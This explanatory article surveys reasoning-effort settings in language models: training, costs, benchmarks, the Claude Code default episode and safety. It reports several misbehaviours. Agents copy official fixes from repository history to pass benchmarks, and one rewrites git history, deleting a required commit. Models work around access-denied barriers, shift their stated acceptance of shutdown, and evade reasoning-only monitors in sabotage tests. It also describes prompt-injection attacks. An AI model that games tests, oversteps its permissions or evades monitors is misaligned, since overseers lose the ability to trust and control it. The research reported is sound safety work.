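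Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was trained to stay within token budgets. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, each training problem had a budget, and an attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, exceeding the budget is worse than being wrong, so a model that is about to run out of tokens does better to guess. Unlike a per-token penalty, this scheme doesn't penalize tokens within the budget. Moonshot started with large budgets and gradually reduced them to get versions that use fewer tokens. With three effort levels and three kinds of task, this produced nine models. Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate all nine, choosing the teacher for each exercise by the kind of task and the effort level.

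Training can also combine a token budget with a reward for brevity. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) receives an effort value that sets its token budget in training. An attempt that uses up the budget earns nothing for correctness, and among equally correct attempts, the shorter one earns more. The first rule trains the model to finish within its budget, and the second encourages it to stop sooner on easy problems.

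Most users choose an effort level rather than a token budget, and the software passes that level to the model as text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025, the developer sets the level to low, medium or high with a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the system message, the instructions placed before the conversation. This works because OpenAI trained the models to reason at different lengths depending on the level given.

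Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses a continuous scale for thinking effort. The lab's *Thinking effort* gives a range from 0 up to, but not including, 1, with presets of 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium, 0.9 for high (the default) and 0.99 for extra high. The model receives the value in a system message, and Raschka reports that training combined this message with a penalty per token. A setting of 0 biases the model towards no reasoning but doesn't rule it out, and a higher setting may still produce a shorter response to a particular question.

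*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how a developer can link an effort value to a penalty per token, which falls exponentially as effort rises. Suppose that the penalty halves with every 10 points of effort, and that on some problem the benefit of one more token halves with every 1,000 tokens already written. The model should stop where the benefit equals the penalty, so each 10 points of effort adds the same 1,000 tokens. On a problem where the benefit fades more slowly, 10 points add more tokens, so the model can still adapt to the problem at every setting. The total penalty is also capped, and once a response reaches the cap, further tokens are not penalized.

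### Does length track difficulty?

Reasoning models write more on harder problems. QwQ's average response grew from 742 tokens on primary-school problems to 9,481 on AIME, and on MATH500 the number of tokens rose steadily over the five levels of difficulty. The number of separate solutions in each response fell from 3.7 at the two easiest levels to 3.0 at the two hardest. Responses to hard problems are therefore longer because each solution is longer, and repetition is worst on easy problems.

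However, harder problems take more steps to write down, so even a model that didn't adapt would write more for them. Llama's responses were 3.3 times as long on MATH500 as on the easier ASDIV, and DeepSeek-R1's were 3.2 times as long. By this crude comparison, DeepSeek-R1 made an ordinary answer about five times as long, whether the problem was easy or hard. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) similarly describe effort settings in newer models as closer to a fixed multiplier than to a budget fitted to the task.

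Long responses can also mean that a model is stuck. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 switched from one line of reasoning to another, often with the word "alternatively", more frequently on harder problems and in incorrect responses, where they sometimes abandoned a promising approach too early. The paper calls this underthinking, although the incorrect responses contain more tokens than the correct ones. A penalty on each token would shorten them but wouldn't teach the model to stay with a good idea.

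The wording of a prompt can change the length of a model's reasoning as much as the difficulty of the task does. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on six coding tasks with four versions of the prompt, and all 72 runs succeeded. With the plain prompt, the model used a median of 55 reasoning tokens. Asking for several approaches, or for deep thinking, increased the reasoning about 15-fold, although the model solved every task without it. The token counts remained small, and Kimi K3 still wasted fewer tokens than the previous generation of Kimi models in most cases.

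### How Claude decides whether to think

Anthropic's Claude models combine an effort level with a decision by the model itself. Unlike ChatGPT's router, which chose before any model had started, Claude judges for each request whether thinking would improve the answer, and if so how much thinking to do. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives the example of a simple factual question, which may get an answer with no thinking at all, and a multistep mathematics problem, which triggers deeper reasoning. The five effort levels shift this judgment:

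| Level | Thinking behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks where speed matters most |
| Medium | Moderate, possibly none on simple questions |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it, and deep on complex tasks |
| Extra high | More readily and more deeply than at high |
| Max | Most readily and most deeply, with no limit on length |

According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting affects all the tokens in a response, including thinking, explanations and tool calls, such as requests to open a file or run a program. At lower effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls and writes less in each. A model that makes fewer calls may also gather less information. On long agent tasks at low effort, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Effort has a weaker effect on the final reply. On Claude Fable 5.2,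 it barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic advises customers to ask for a shorter reply in the prompt instead.

No level guarantees that Claude will think, because the level is only guidance and the request also affects whether it thinks. In a series of tool calls, Claude usually does most of its reasoning at the start, and later steps that only process a result may have none, even at max. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic therefore warns developers not to write software that relies on every response beginning with thinking.

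The effort level doesn't cap token use either. The only hard limit on a request is the maximum number of output tokens, which covers thinking and the reply together. If Claude thinks at length, it can reach the limit before finishing its answer. The developer can then raise the limit if the problem needed the reasoning, or lower the effort if it didn't. During a task with many tool calls, the limit applies to each request separately, so it doesn't cap token use for the whole task.

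Customers can also influence the decision through their prompts. A sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" makes thinking more likely for one message, and an instruction in the system prompt does so for the whole conversation. The effect depends on the exact phrasing, and asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its thinking. *Steering thinking* gives no figure for how often Claude skips thinking it needed. It advises customers to run a sample of their own requests with and without such instructions and compare quality, token use and waiting time.

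### Why changing the effort discards the cache

In a long conversation, each new request contains everything written so far. With prompt caching, the provider can avoid processing it all again by keeping the KV cache of the earlier text, and can charge less for the part it reuses. This works only if the beginning of the new request matches the stored text exactly, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

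Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt. When a developer changes the level for the whole request, the prompt no longer matches the cached version, and the system has to process the later text again. Anthropic demonstrates this with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and three questions about it. The system stored 3,546 tokens in the cache on the first request and read all of them back on the second. The third request changed the effort from medium to low, so the system read nothing from the cache and stored the same 3,546 tokens again.

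In a long conversation, this can cost more than the lower effort saves. Suppose the cache holds 100,000 tokens, reading them costs a tenth of the normal input price, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Reading the cache costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens, while processing the text again costs as much as 100,000. The difference of 90,000 equals the price of 18,000 output tokens, so lowering the effort for one easy question saves money only if it avoids more output than that.

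Anthropic recommends choosing one effort level for each conversation and keeping it. Its newer models also have a trial feature that changes the effort for a single message while preserving the cache. A written request to think more or less also preserves it. Moonshot AI was advising developers to choose a level at the start even before Kimi K3 had more than one, because switching later might invalidate the cache. A model that decides for itself how much to think at a given level avoids this problem, since the text before the new message stays the same.

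### The Claude Code episode of 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which the model reads, edits and runs code over long sessions. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. Some users then complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let users do more before they reached their usage limits. Users soon began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a menu for choosing the level,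 but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and later called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

A small average loss can be serious for some users. If medium effort made no difference on nine tasks out of ten but lowered success on the tenth by 20 points, the average would fall by only two points. People who use the tool mainly for difficult work would see a much larger drop. Errors also add up over long sessions, as they do over many early-exit tokens. Over 50 steps, a drop from 99% to 98% success per step cuts the chance of completing the task from 61% to 36%. Anthropic hasn't published results detailed enough to show whether either explanation applies.

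Two other faults, unrelated to the effort setting, reduced the quality of Claude Code in the same weeks. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the system keep deleting it at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

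Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The three problems overlapped only in part:

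| Dates in 2026 | Problems affecting Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort by default |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium effort by default and the caching bug |
| 7–10 April | Caching bug |
| 16–20 April | Instruction to write less |

Complaints from the first three weeks are the best evidence about the effort setting, because neither of the other faults was present then. But Anthropic found these early reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Complaints from late March onwards could be due to the bug, the lower effort or both. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so two users with the same settings could have had very different experiences.

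The most widely shared analysis doesn't settle the matter. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, which found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code and that its thinking had become shallower. Both changes are consistent with lower effort, which reduces tool calls as well as thinking, but they began in late February, before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing the full reasoning, so a drop in visible thinking didn't mean that the model was thinking less.

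Another user, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, complained that the model had done careless work for two weeks even with effort set to max. The caching bug might explain this, but the lower default can't, because he had overridden it. Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had made the model worse on purpose. Anthropic denied this, and Cherny said that the lower default was a response to complaints about token use and that a pop-up had told users about it. In mid-April, people with Pro plans couldn't change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work.

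Anthropic has since made medium the default again for two newer models in its API, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. That doesn't necessarily repeat the trade-off of March, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic notes that this is the case for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, and tells customers to test the levels again when they change models.

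## What higher effort settings buy

A customer who picks an effort level doesn't see how another level would have handled the same request. To compare levels, Sun and colleagues tested eight models at every effort level: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and benchmark, they changed only the effort level and kept the tasks, the prompts and the software around the model the same.

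Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, need a single reply to each question. Sun and colleagues ran AIME's 30 problems ten times each per level and GPQA Diamond's 198 science questions four times each. In the other two benchmarks, the model works as an agent over many calls. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. SWE-Bench Pro has real programming problems from 11 code repositories, and Sun and colleagues used 44 of the problems. To limit the expense, they ran each agent task once per level and didn't test the OpenAI and Anthropic models at max, so the highest level for those models is extra high.

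They call reasoning effort a credence good, an economists' term for something whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. Car repairs are an example. If a mechanic replaces two parts and the car runs again, the owner still doesn't know whether replacing one would have been enough.

Even the name of an effort level can mislead a buyer. In the test of Claude Sonnet 5 that averaged 7.0 cents per call, Moon left effort unset, which the documentation says is the same as setting it to high. Another 150 calls with effort explicitly set to high averaged 8.0 cents, a difference too large to be chance, and gave only two more correct answers.

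### Most of the gain comes early

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at each level shows where extra reasoning helped:

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected version | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

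Switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 9 to 41 points, and increasing effort from low to extra high added at most 6 more. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the same family, gained more from the higher levels. Going from low to extra high raised its score from 75.7% to 96.7% on AIME and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench.

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort level that it solved at a lower one, which averages like these don't show. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it failed all four attempts at medium on five questions it had solved at low. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest levels.

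Chance could explain these losses, so they don't show that higher effort made the model less able to do these tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either effort level and tries once at each, it will solve the task only at the lower level 16% of the time and only at the higher level another 16% of the time. If effort made no difference, 13 changed results would split eight to five or more unevenly in 58% of cases.

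Sun and colleagues checked this with published runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run passed at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Going from high to extra high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven. But chance can also produce such losses, since a task with a 20% success rate at both levels would count as lost 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that reversals were about as common as chance would produce, and they don't claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

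They argue that the reversals still matter because a user gets one run, not the average. That is true, so a higher level shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of a better result. But a single run at low effort involves the same luck, so the reversals aren't a reason to prefer a lower level.

### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of each effort level on tasks that a model solved at every level. From low to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, cost rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model, from its lowest level to its highest, was 42-fold. Cost also rose on DeepSWE, about four- to fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

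Longer thinking explains only part of the higher cost. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens accounted for $0.43 of that increase, because the model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and each call resends the task's whole history.

The same effect can make switching reasoning off expensive. On tasks it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. If each call adds the same amount of text to the history, four times as many calls mean about 14 times as much input. Luna's input charges rose about 12-fold, which far outweighed the savings on thinking tokens.

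*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, over four benchmarks, Kimi K3 used fewer tokens in total at low effort than with reasoning off, and solved slightly more tasks. On a customer-service test and a programming test, it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls with reasoning off as it did at low effort.

These comparisons measure the waste on easy tasks but leave out the tasks that only higher effort can solve, which are the reason to use it. Results per solved task can look different. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing 10% of episodes to 90% as its effort rose, while its token cost hardly changed.

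A benchmark can also be too easy to show any benefit from higher effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on one task at all five effort levels, and the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are problems that developers of real projects have since fixed, and the agent's copy of the project can still contain the fix in its version history. GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high.

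With reasoning off, the model solved one task in 15 calls for $0.19. At extra-high effort it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, replaced its own file with the official one and checked that the two matched exactly. Both runs counted as successes, but the second took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

Sun and colleagues then built a corrected version of the benchmark. They removed the old version history and blocked most internet access, but kept the same 44 tasks and the same tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at extra high was 59.1%, compared with 77.3% in the original. The other models did worse too:

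| Model | Original, lowest → highest level | Corrected, lowest → highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
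| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

Averaged over the eight models, the gain from the lowest effort level to the highest was 26 points in the original version and only 8 in the corrected one. (The lowest level is the lowest with reasoning on, which for GLM-5.2 is "high".) Most of the apparent gain from higher effort on this benchmark probably came from access to the answer.

The 8-point figure may be somewhat too low. At extra high, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up the fix online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks, and these blocked attempts used up calls. The benchmark also counts a run that costs more than $5 as a failure even if the solution passes, which penalises the more expensive levels. Each of the 44 tasks is worth 2.3 points, so the figures for single models are rough. Outside a benchmark, a programmer may be glad if the agent finds an existing fix.

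Agents at higher effort also checked their own work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Checking helps only if the model checks the right thing. In a repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at its lower level. At max, it made more checks but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the test required.

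### Choosing the level beforehand

If some tasks need high effort and others don't, the level should ideally be chosen for each task. Sun and colleagues calculated the results of an oracle that picks the cheapest level that succeeded on a task, or the cheapest level overall if none did. On Terminal-Bench, the oracle would solve more tasks than any fixed level, but part of that advantage is luck, as with the oracles for routers.

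They also gave each model the task description and a list of effort levels, and told it to pick the lowest level that would be enough. This was not consistently better than picking levels at random. With Kimi K3 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, both methods solved 79.5% of the tasks, and the model's own choices saved 3.1% of the cost. He and colleagues' forecasts from bug reports failed in much the same way, so the description of a programming task seems to contain little information about how much computation the task needs.

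A system can also choose how much effort to use during the task, so it doesn't have to judge a long task from its first paragraph. *Ares* (2026) trains a separate router that chooses low, medium or high effort for an agent's next step, based on the goal and everything the agent has done so far. According to *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), Ares used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with a similar success rate.

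### Retrying at top effort after a failure

The best-performing policy in Sun and colleagues' study, which they call naïve laddering, is a cascade with a single model. It tries every task at the lowest effort with reasoning on, checks the result, and makes a fresh attempt at the highest effort only if the check fails.

Suppose a low-effort attempt uses 0.3 times as much computation as an average top-effort attempt, and the 40% of tasks that fail are retried at top effort. If each retry uses the average amount, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, a saving of 30%. But the tasks that fail tend to be the hard ones, on which models produce the longest reasoning. If each retry uses 1.75 times the average, the total is 1.0 and there is no saving.

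Compared with always using the highest level, the results were:

| Benchmark | Median saving | Models for which retrying was cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 25.3% | 8 of 8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.5% | 8 of 8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 15.5% | 7 of 8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −1.7% | 4 of 8 |

On Terminal-Bench, the individual results ranged from a saving of 30.5% for Kimi K3 to an extra cost of 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Including the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, improves the median Terminal-Bench result to a saving of 11.6%. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

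The policy also solved at least as many tasks as the highest level for every model and benchmark, but the method of calculation guarantees this. Sun and colleagues combined stored runs instead of running the policy live, and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the top-effort run had passed. By this count, success for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.0% to 88.6%.

A single attempt at top effort is therefore an unfair comparison. The fair one is with two attempts at top effort, the second made only if the first fails. Sun and colleagues report this for five models on DeepSWE, with the success rate and the average cost per task:

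| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high, then extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

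For every model, two attempts at top effort solved more tasks than starting at low effort, by 3 to 14 points, and cost 12% to 60% more. Whether the extra success is worth the money depends on the model. Each additional task solved by starting at extra high cost about $73 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's figure was so low because it solved almost nothing at low effort, so a first attempt there was nearly always wasted.

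The policy's other advantage is that it checks answers with the benchmark's own grader. On AIME and GPQA, that grader is the answer key, so the two benchmarks with the largest savings are the least realistic tests of the policy. A programming project's own tests may miss errors that the benchmark's tests catch.

The policy can tolerate some of these errors. On Terminal-Bench, retries rescued about 12% of all tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the check wrongly accepted half of the failed first attempts, retries would rescue only about 6%, and the policy would no longer succeed more often than a single attempt at top effort. It would still be cheaper, since it would make fewer retries.

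### Does higher effort ever make results worse?

The claim that higher effort often lowers accuracy comes largely from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. The abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this. The results section reports only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a count of 21 or more would occur about one time in five. The finding is evidence that higher effort often failed to improve accuracy, but not that it lowered it.

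This comparison also covers only old models and modest amounts of reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues tested three Claude models from 2025 with reasoning off and with it set to "high", a budget of 4,096 tokens, and o4-mini at low and high effort. They ran most of the evaluations only once because repeating them would have cost too much.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, with three runs per task. Its agents each spend a simulated working day in an organisation, on 100 tasks that are technically easy but require judgment about other people. All nine models tested at two effort levels scored better at the higher one, by 1.7 to 26.3 points. Only the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were statistically significant individually, but all nine models would improve by chance less than 1% of the time.

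The improvement was expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 48.7% of the workdays at low effort and 57.3% at max, but the cost per day attempted rose from $1.05 to $7.54. Each successful day therefore cost about $2.20 at low and $13.20 at max. Switching to a better model was a much cheaper way to improve than raising the effort level. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort completed 55.1% of days for $0.43 per attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 at max completed 47.0% for $2.55.

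In some cases, a model really did get worse at higher effort. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model seven pictures from inside a physical apparatus and asks which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. With that many questions, chance does not easily explain either change.

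The results also varied between types of apparatus. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 40% to 100% on a set of driven pendulums and from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in a transparent material. Each type has only ten questions, so the drop is only two answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that thinks longer may notice more details in the pictures and misread them.

Another possible reason is that the output length limit was the same at both levels, so longer thinking left less room for the answer. Lin and colleagues used a follow-up call to complete unfinished answers, but that may not have recovered everything.

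Limits of this kind explain at least one other decline. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, higher effort significantly improved five of ten models, made no difference to four and harmed one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it kept repeating its reasoning and ran out of its 20 permitted steps in 91.9% of its failed attempts. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, which Sun and colleagues kept the same at every effort level, so time may have run out on some of the tasks lost at higher effort.

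In a live setting, events continue while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in the video game League of Legends, and none of its three models completed more tasks at medium or high effort than at low. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. Delay may be part of the reason, since a good move is of little use if it comes too late, but the benchmark doesn't separate delay from other effects of effort.

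Even when the highest effort setting doesn't make results worse, it can add little. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of Kimi K3, going from low to high raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from high to max did not measurably improve it. Of the extra tokens used at max, 81% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and only 12% went to tasks that the model had failed at high and solved at max.

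## Safety and manipulation when computation varies

A model that reasons briefly because a request looks easy may also reason briefly about whether it should comply. Most tests of effort settings measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether this happens. Anyone who can influence the input to an adaptive system can also influence how much computation it gets, which gives them a new way to interfere with the system.

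### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with different amounts of reasoning, without training them specifically against the attacks. In some tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text, where an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. In others, it looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

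In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning, though it sometimes rose at first. For example, when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a model that did very little reasoning failed to follow the attacker's instruction.

More reasoning did little to stop an automated attacker that could rephrase each request for harmful information up to 25 times. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. It often removed the harmful intent from the request, leaving a question the model's rules allowed it to answer, but the grader still counted the answer as a success. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the mismatch between the grader and the rules rather than to a lack of robustness. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule only when it is clear what the rule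 forbids.

They also asked 40 people to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels and then tried them at the other four:

| Level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
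| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but they succeeded at every level. The top three levels also resisted borrowed prompts about equally well.

Within every level except the lowest, the pattern was the opposite of the one in these averages. Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in responses of median length. Unusually long reasoning can mean that the model is stuck in an unproductive loop, so a developer can't assume that the longest response is the safest.

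Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust with more reasoning. The effect reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning, since longer reasoning has more places for harmful details to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such disclosure would be about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra computation helps most in models that are already robust, so it is a poor substitute for safety training.

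All these studies involve an attacker. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model worse even without an attacker. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. They also drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This drop doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a confused model may write more.

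Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety, including one about being switched off. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. They chose to analyse this set because its trends were the clearest, while most of the others were flat or noisy. The questions measure what a model writes about itself, which may differ from what it would do, and Claude's longer answers often included doubts about whether the stated preference was real.

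The two main studies are compatible because OpenAI's clearest gains came on tasks with a definite rule to follow, while a model asked about being switched off has no rule to check its answer against. Neither result justifies assuming that a model tested at one effort level will behave the same way at another.

Yet most of the misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for maximum effort. In one test, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A customer who uses low effort can't assume the same rates, and it isn't obvious whether they would rise or fall. Less reasoning could lower them by leaving less room to plan a workaround, or raise them by leaving less room to consider whether the workaround is allowed.

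The card compares evaluation awareness, where the model's reasoning mentions being tested, at two effort levels. Apollo Research, an outside group, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at extra high effort and 50.6% at max. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good behaviour at max is harder to interpret. Part of the rise may occur simply because longer reasoning has more room for such mentions.

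### What a monitor can read

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A second model, called a monitor, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify what the first model did and why.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) introduced a set of tests for this. In some, the model receives a hint and the monitor must tell whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor looks for signs of cheating on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so catching 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72.

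Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions. The study also found that a developer can replace a model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model matches the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same trade-off. On these tests, its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and OpenAI attributes most of the average gap to Astra's shorter reasoning. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote almost nothing. In three tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. In two others, the gap remained, and Astra's reasoning justified answers as though they were independent of the test's intervention, which had influenced them.

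Seeing a model's actions doesn't always make up for missing text. A monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without seeing any reasoning. But if a model does badly on a test, its actions alone may not reveal whether it failed on purpose. Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but in one test this was because Astra hid stolen data more clumsily.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When prompted to reason in a particular form, such as only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In a sabotage test where the prompt told the model to hide what it was doing, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, particularly at lower effort. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was designed for the test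 and could also see its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing anything down. The range of such tasks has grown, and OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

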